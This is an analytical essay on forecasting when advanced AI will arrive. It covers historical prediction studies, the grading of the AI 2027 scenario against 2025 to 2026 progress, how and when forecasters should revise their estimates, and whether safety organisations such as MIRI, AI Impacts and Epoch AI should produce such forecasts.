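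The predictions often differed by fifty years or so. Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They found no support for the popular claim that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

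Someone who gives human-level AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median arrival date twenty years ahead, so repeating that forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. But it is hard to justify keeping the estimate at 3.4% for so long, because if it had been right since 1956, there would have been only about a 9% chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the full set with 15 predictions that had already failed, and found much the same pattern of waiting times. They suggested that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. This comparison is weak because only predictions with short waiting times could have failed already. For example, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away.

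### The misread column

Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on, for example, a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups.

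Both authors accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding between them about what the data meant, and noted that Grace could find it only because they had published the data. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people worked on:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
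| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so these differences don't show that the researchers know more.

In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median date in Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' own coding gave a median of 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Predictors' ages had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (r = −0.017), which is further evidence against the claim about lifespans.

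In the cleaned data, all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. This fits early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism, but the 63 researchers whom the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s were more pessimistic than those six. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats his survey as substantial evidence that researchers then were not much more optimistic than researchers today. People who make public statements also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys, so the early failures reflect who spoke publicly more than what the field believed.

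### Misses in both directions

Recent forecasts of nearer events have erred in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The log scores, where lower is better, are 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, so both groups did badly, but the experts did better. This result is weak evidence that the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk is also closer to the truth, because it comes from one mathematics contest and someone can underestimate AI's abilities and still judge its dangers correctly.

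Forecasters in a survey about 2025 expected the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating benchmark scores isn't a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still forecast a late date, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter. Epoch AI sees this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company whose founders expect slower change. A benchmark result can't settle that disagreement, because both sides could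 have predicted the score correctly.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 is the most admired long forecast in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly everything right but lists some misses. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI's first success at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. His record is a good reason to take his later forecasts seriously, but people noticed the essay partly because it succeeded. If 100 people each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one of them got nine or more right would be about two in three.

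### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has graded its own scenario more systematically. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared actual progress with the scenario's predictions. The group estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
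| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark score started at 72% and rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the expected 13. The time horizon is harder to grade because the group's published graph contained an error. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that reached superhuman coding in early 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph.

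The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group averaged within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Uplift had one of the lowest scores, 17%. According to a comment at Second Thoughts by someone who appears to have done the grading, this is mostly because the group later lowered its estimate of the starting point. The group had written the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2 and will reach 1.5 in a year, but it actually starts at 1 and reaches 1.25. Uplift has risen 83% as much as she predicted, but measured from her mistaken starting point, it has covered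 only 17% of the predicted distance.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the group's model, computing power and staff grow more slowly, which shifts the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Some of the increase may come from its decision to stop grading the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. It also reported failed predictions. Unlike in the story, the Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public thought about AI.

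METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. By November, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this several months ahead of the scenario, in which AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because METR estimated how fast one company's capabilities were improving, which depends only partly on AI's help with software research. The finding also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026.

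Grading works best for a scenario's numerical predictions. A commenter on a forum copy of the February grading objected that claims about whether an AI is aligned can't be tested until something goes badly wrong. The scenario can therefore be roughly right about pace without this being much evidence for either of its endings.

### Back-testing and sensitivity analysis

Hanson and Roodman could back-test their growth models because they had centuries of data to withhold, but models of AI research have no comparable history. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa thinks back-testing his model is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. With each setting at the midpoint of its range, AI that did 5% of the work would raise research output by only about 1%, so assumptions of fast and slow automation would fit the years before 2025 almost equally well.

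Parts of such a model can still be tested. For example, METR's original seven-month doubling time soon proved too long. Kwa's model will also become easier to test as automation grows, because good studies of uplift could confirm or contradict the automated share it gives for each year.

A sensitivity analysis needs no new data. Kwa varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others from their ranges. The pace of automation and diminishing returns to software research mattered most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Even the relative importance of labour and computing power hardly mattered, because both grow quickly in the model. Researchers can use such results to decide what to measure next, but not to detect a missing cause or an error outside the ranges the modeller tried.

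Armstrong and Sotala suggested examining a model's structure by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect left out of the model, and asking whether the model would still have worked. Hanson's sequence of growth modes treats the industrial revolution as more or less due when it came. Someone who believes that it required Protestantism, and that Protestantism succeeded by luck, can't also accept Hanson's model. Moore's law held up better under this exercise, since it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The exercise exposes assumptions that are hard to see in a fitted curve, though it can't show who is right about history.

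### How the published dates have moved

Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that he and Kokotajlo have given for general AI, which they now define as AI that at least matches top human experts.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
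| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had moved even further, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020. His and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and four years apart in January 2026, mostly because Lifland changed his. Since they work together and use the same model, their convergence is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

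The Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers exaggerated how much later the forecast became between the scenario and the December 2025 model. They compared the scenario's most likely year with the new model's median, which would have been later even if the forecast had not changed.

The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for general AI forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men moved their dates earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Metaculus's median for "weakly general AI" instead moved later, from 2027 to 2028.

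### When a moving forecast is a fault

A forecaster should revise her forecast when evidence arrives, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the revision. If she expects to give an event a higher probability next month, she already has a reason to raise it today. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later.

This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to a median date. A forecaster might think two accounts of AI progress are equally likely. One gives a bell curve for the arrival date centred 3 years ahead with a standard deviation of 1 year, and the other gives one centred 15 years ahead with a standard deviation of 5. Her combined median is 5 years ahead. If she learns which account is right, her median will move either 2 years earlier or 10 years later, so on average she expects it to move 4 years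 later. Her probability of arrival within 5 years is 50%, and will become either 98% or 2%, which averages 50%.

The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow its forecasts on average, but that evidence for later dates could easily widen them, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

The passage of time also causes some drift. If a forecaster gave the past year a 5% chance and nothing happened, her new median is her old 52.5th percentile. If each year near the median holds about 10% of the probability, her median moves about three months later. This effect is too small to explain why Kokotajlo's median moved by almost four years between January 2025 and January 2026.

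Another test is how much a forecaster's probabilities move. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in the probability of an event should add up, on average, to p(1−p), where p is the starting probability. From 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 40% and up to 80% again has already reached 0.41, and the total will rise again when the question resolves. One such path could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose totals are regularly above p(1−p) is overreacting. Applying this test to AI timelines would require groups to publish their probabilities for the same fixed dates at every update, in addition to their medians.

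The reasons for a revision also help in judging a forecast. Most of the three-to-five-year shift in December 2025 came from correcting or extending the equations, which the group could in principle have done before publication, so the shift is evidence of a fault in the April 2025 model. The April 2026 update is easier to defend. METR had improved its tests, new models had continued the faster trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already in the calculation, so he may have counted some of the model's success twice.

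Some movement in forecasts is noise. A forecaster commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update gave his own dates, withdrew part of what he had said after looking at them more closely, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

Forecasters can also update too late, as Mowshowitz thinks many did in November 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress had sped up at least 1.5-fold. Forecasters had reason to discount a company's account of itself and to give some weight to an outside check. But those who gave Anthropic's figure even moderate credence should have updated partway in September and made a smaller revision in November.

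## Whether a safety organisation should do this work

The Singularity Institute released The Uncertain Future in December 2009, while it was asking donors to fund research on "friendly" AI, meaning superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with human ones. The application could estimate when AI would arrive, but not how dangerous it would be or how much the Institute's research would help. Critics soon asked about both.

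### The demand for numbers

In 2010 a critic on the forum LessWrong asked the Institute to set out mathematically why friendly AI was its top priority. The critic wanted the Institute's probabilities and the reasoning behind them, including the chance that AI would develop gradually, the chance that a superhuman AI could do great harm without other advanced technology, and the possible harm from slowing research down. Without these inputs, nobody outside the Institute could recalculate its conclusion that superhuman AI would probably be fatal unless researchers first learned how to make it friendly.

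Michael Anissimov, who had worked on The Uncertain Future, had defended the use of numbers that July. He pointed out that people can record, check and update a probability, while a phrase like "pretty likely" has to be turned into a number first. This is a good reason to state a probability, but it doesn't answer the critic's question about where the number came from.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a different difficulty in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but he had so little idea of the Institute's chance of success that he couldn't confidently place it above any threshold, however low. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that someone can be sure a probability is at least one in a thousand without knowing its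 exact value. That helps only if there is evidence for the lower limit, and Karnofsky thought he had none. He also complained that the arguments for charities of this kind would sound equally good whatever the facts were. A forecast based on data at least avoids that fault, because different data would change it.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of a phone call about the Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it, put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He suggested that he and Karnofsky spend a day going through the evidence behind their estimates to see if they could narrow the gap. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built. Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook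 before the internet was in use. Comparing probabilities wouldn't have settled these objections, because two people who both put the risk at 20% can still disagree about whether research done in 2011 would reduce it.

A year later, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario relied on many more assumptions than it appeared to. He gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He was also over 90% confident that launching an AI the Institute believed to be friendly would cause a disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this second figure, so the LessWrong critic's complaint about the Institute's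 numbers could also be made about his.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a "tool" that works out an answer and displays it, as Google Maps does, rather than an "agent" that acts on the answer. Companies now sell agents, which counts against that expectation. His doubts about the Institute's theory have held up better, since companies train their models on text and feedback, and nobody writes out a formal goal for them to maximise. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the objections and generally agreed that each was either correct or something the Institute had not clearly answered in writing.

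### MIRI's turn to mathematics

In April 2013 the Institute, by then called MIRI, held a party to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute (Muehlhauser 2013, *Greetings from The Executive Director*). It had previously done a good deal of what it called strategic research, which studies how technologies will develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. This included The Uncertain Future, Armstrong and Sotala's study of old predictions, and Yudkowsky's work on the economics of an intelligence explosion.

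MIRI (2013) still considered good strategic research very valuable, and one researcher, Carl Shulman, was due to spend nearly all of that year on it. But few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the earlier analysis had never been written up clearly. Mathematicians, however, could work on a well-defined problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on it within hours. MIRI also thought it had an advantage in research on friendly AI, and small workshops on the mathematics cost only about $5,000 each.

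Muehlhauser's review of MIRI's work, *2013 in review* (2014), lists 12 papers and book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. An in-depth post took 10 to 60 hours of staff time. This work usually changed MIRI's views only slightly, for example about how long computer chips would keep improving. Muehlhauser thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of research to get a 2:1 update on an important question, meaning evidence twice as likely under one answer as under the other. He concluded that the field needed more researchers, and that MIRI should mostly explain existing work and describe open questions for others to study.

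MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) said that MIRI would finish a few pending projects and then leave most strategic research to others, mainly the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Some of the forecasting continued at AI Impacts, a website that Paul Christiano had started with Katja Grace, then a part-time researcher at MIRI. A donor gave MIRI money to improve the site, and MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) announced the new version. AI Impacts was founded on the premises that the details of AI's arrival matter, since seven years to prepare is very different from seventy, and that existing data can improve people's guesses about those details. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reports that the project received two grants that year, of $8,700 and $49,310, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

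### What a forecast is worth

Whether AI is seven or seventy years away matters to an organisation only to the extent that it would change what the organisation does. Suppose a safety organisation can afford either to develop emergency measures for today's AI companies or to train a new generation of researchers, but not both. It puts the chance that AI comes early at 30%.

| Choice | Value if AI comes early | Value if AI comes late | Expected value |
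|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Training researchers | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |

Without further information, it should train researchers, which has an expected value of 3.5. If it could find out for certain when AI would come, it would always choose the right project, and the expected value would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. The difference of 3 is the value of perfect information, the most that any forecast could be worth to this organisation.

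A more realistic study might be right two times out of three, so its result would be a 2:1 update. If it pointed to early arrival, the organisation's probability of early arrival would rise from 30% to 46%, and it would switch to emergency measures. If it pointed to late arrival, the probability would fall to 18%, and the organisation would train researchers as planned. The expected value with the study is 4.3, which is 0.8 more than without it. If the value of each project is proportional to the money spent on it, the organisation should be willing to spend up to 19% of its budget on the study.

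Muehlhauser guessed that the study would take ten doctoral theses. If each cost $200,000, the total would be $2 million, more than the $1.7 million MIRI hoped to raise in all of 2014. But ten organisations of that size facing the same choice could together justify spending $3.3 million. A forecast can therefore be too expensive for one safety organisation but worth the cost to the field as a whole, which is a good argument for having a separate group produce it and publish the results.

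A forecast is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. In this example, training researchers is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival is below one third. A study that could only move the estimate from 30% to 28% or 32% would be useless here, however accurate it was. A forecast would also be worth nothing if emergency measures were worth 6 when AI came late, because they would then be the better choice in both cases. The same is true if the organisation has already hired people who can do only one of the projects. If Karnofsky and Amodei were right that no early research would help, every entry in the table would be zero, and knowing the date would have no value.

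Hedging also reduces the value of a forecast. If half the money buys about 70% of a project's benefit, the organisation could get an expected value of 4.6 by splitting its budget between the projects, and perfect information would add only 1.9.

MIRI's decisions suggest that forecasts did little to guide it. In its 2013 strategy and 2014 plan, its reasons for turning to mathematics were whom it could hire, what other groups were doing and how productive its workshops had been. Neither document gives an expected date for AI as a reason. A grant-maker has more projects to choose from than a mathematics institute, so a forecast is more likely to change its decisions. The Future Fund, for example, was willing to change direction if its estimate of AI risk fell far enough. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky later worked, had its own staff build forecasting models.

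### Time and motives

Forecasting also takes people away from technical work. Yudkowsky spent most of January to March 2013 on strategic research, although MIRI believed he had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory of friendly AI. Forecasting can take much less time when good data already exist. Kwa built a model for METR in 15 hours, though the measurements behind it had taken far longer to collect.

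A safety organisation may also have a financial motive to publish alarming numbers, since people donate more to prevent a disaster they consider likely. Even without that motive, its staff would probably give higher estimates of the danger than most people, because those who think it is small rarely apply. The AI Futures Project's record is evidence against a simple version of this criticism, since the model that followed *AI 2027* gave later dates. Letting readers change a model's inputs, as The Uncertain Future did, also limits a biased author's influence on the result.

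Karnofsky thought the Institute avoided tests of its ability. He suggested that it prove itself with commercially useful inventions, such as speech recognition. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use. Forecasts of events a year or two away are a more relevant test, and a safety organisation can publish them without starting a business. They test its understanding of AI progress much better than they test its estimates of catastrophe.

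The argument that nobody else will do the work has become much weaker. In October 2026 Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is nearly 400 times the total of the two grants that supported AI Impacts in 2015.

### Epoch AI, Mechanize and the race

A published forecast can also make AI arrive sooner if it persuades companies, investors or governments to spend more. Suppose that, in the example, early arrival does 20 units of harm whichever project the organisation chooses. Publishing a perfect forecast would then be worse than having no forecast only if it raised the chance of early arrival by more than 20 percentage points, from 30% to over 50%. For the study that is right two times out of three, the limit is 5 points. Keeping the forecast private would avoid speeding up AI, but other safety organisations couldn't use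 it and critics couldn't check it.

Nobody has measured how much forecasts speed up AI. The leading laboratories probably learn little from forecasts, because they know more about their own progress than outsiders do. Investors and smaller companies have more to learn.

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces and training data so that AI can learn to do people's jobs. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the angry reaction to the company's aim of automating all work. Some critics accused the founders of betrayal because donors who wanted to make AI safer had funded Epoch research that Mechanize might now use to speed AI up. Others replied that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk and that Epoch had never promised to be a safety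 organisation. Epoch's founding statement, *Announcing Epoch*, described its mission as clarifying when and how transformative AI would be developed.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he described the organisation as neutral on whether faster AI progress is good. It would take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. People with opposite aims can evidently use the same knowledge of AI trends, so a donor who pays for public data can't limit its benefits to safety.

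Epoch's handling of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned, was a clearer mistake. Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, so those who didn't ask could not consider it when deciding whether to help. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems, which Epoch admits reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch has since promised to disclose funders before releasing a benchmark, to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give companies equal access.

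Epoch works for investors too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for a division of the hedge fund Bridgewater and research for Sequoia Capital Global Equities on how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares so it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in companies whose progress it measures. Because Epoch discloses this interest, readers can allow for it, but they can't tell how much it has influenced Epoch's choice of questions.

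### Forecasts as politics

O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that predictions of superintelligence serve the companies building it, because they justify huge investments and present executives as humanity's guardians. He says they also distract from present harms, such as the algorithms that control warehouse workers' movements. He thinks predictions can make themselves come true, because money and researchers go to the predicted technology instead of to alternatives.

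He also claims that the expected wait for general AI stays at about five to twenty years, near enough to attract investment and far enough away to put off accountability. But in the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. His argument about funding is more convincing. Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the money in donations for which Epoch lists an amount, so its interests could have a large effect on which questions Epoch studies.

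A company's financial interest in a prediction doesn't make the prediction false, and O'Sullivan does little to estimate when AI might reach human level. But he is right that people often treat superintelligence as inevitable. A probability distribution can counter this by including the chance that superintelligence comes late or never. Stating the forecast's conditions, as the AI Futures Project does, also helps, because governments can then ask how the dates would change if they slowed development.

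### Who should do the forecasting

Five kinds of organisation now do this work, and their strengths differ:

| Forecaster | Access to evidence | Independence | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation (METR, MIRI's governance team) | Sometimes inside AI companies | Has a position on AI risk | Testing AI or analysing policy |
| Dedicated group (AI Futures Project) | Mostly public data | Has strong public views on AI policy | Building models and scenarios |
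| Independent institute (Epoch AI, Forecasting Research Institute) | Public data, surveys and some contracts | Neutral on policy but dependent on funders | Collecting data and expert opinion |
| Government (UK AI Security Institute, International AI Safety Report) | By agreement, or by law where one exists | Depends on political priorities | Assembling experts and advising ministers |
| AI company | Its own models, staff and records | Profits from the technology | Knowledge of its own systems |

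Access often comes with restrictions on publishing. METR's report on Anthropic, for instance, appeared without its most important evidence. In 2025 Epoch considered testing models before release, but worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

AI companies have the fullest evidence, including figures on how much of their own research AI now does, but outsiders often can't reproduce their results. For example, Anthropic adapted Epoch's capabilities index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

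Governments can require companies to share information, though a later government can drop the requirement. In 2023 an American executive order made developers of the most powerful models report technical details to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. O'Sullivan objects that the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute centres on extreme, hypothetical risks. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, has a wider range of contributors, but a panel that has to agree on a text is better suited to reviewing evidence than to committing to a probability distribution.

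The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't need access to secret models, because it asks other people for their forecasts. It can include people who disagree about AI risk, which a safety organisation would find hard to do with its own staff. Its results are limited by what participants know, and most haven't seen inside the leading companies. The AI Futures Project can put all this evidence into one model, but it also campaigns on AI policy, so readers have more reason to check its assumptions.

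A safety organisation can take its data and most of its probabilities from these groups, but it has to work out for itself which of its decisions depend on them. The organisation in the example needs to know what each of its projects would achieve if AI came early or late, and whether outside forecasters put the chance of early arrival above one third, but it doesn't need its own distribution over dates.
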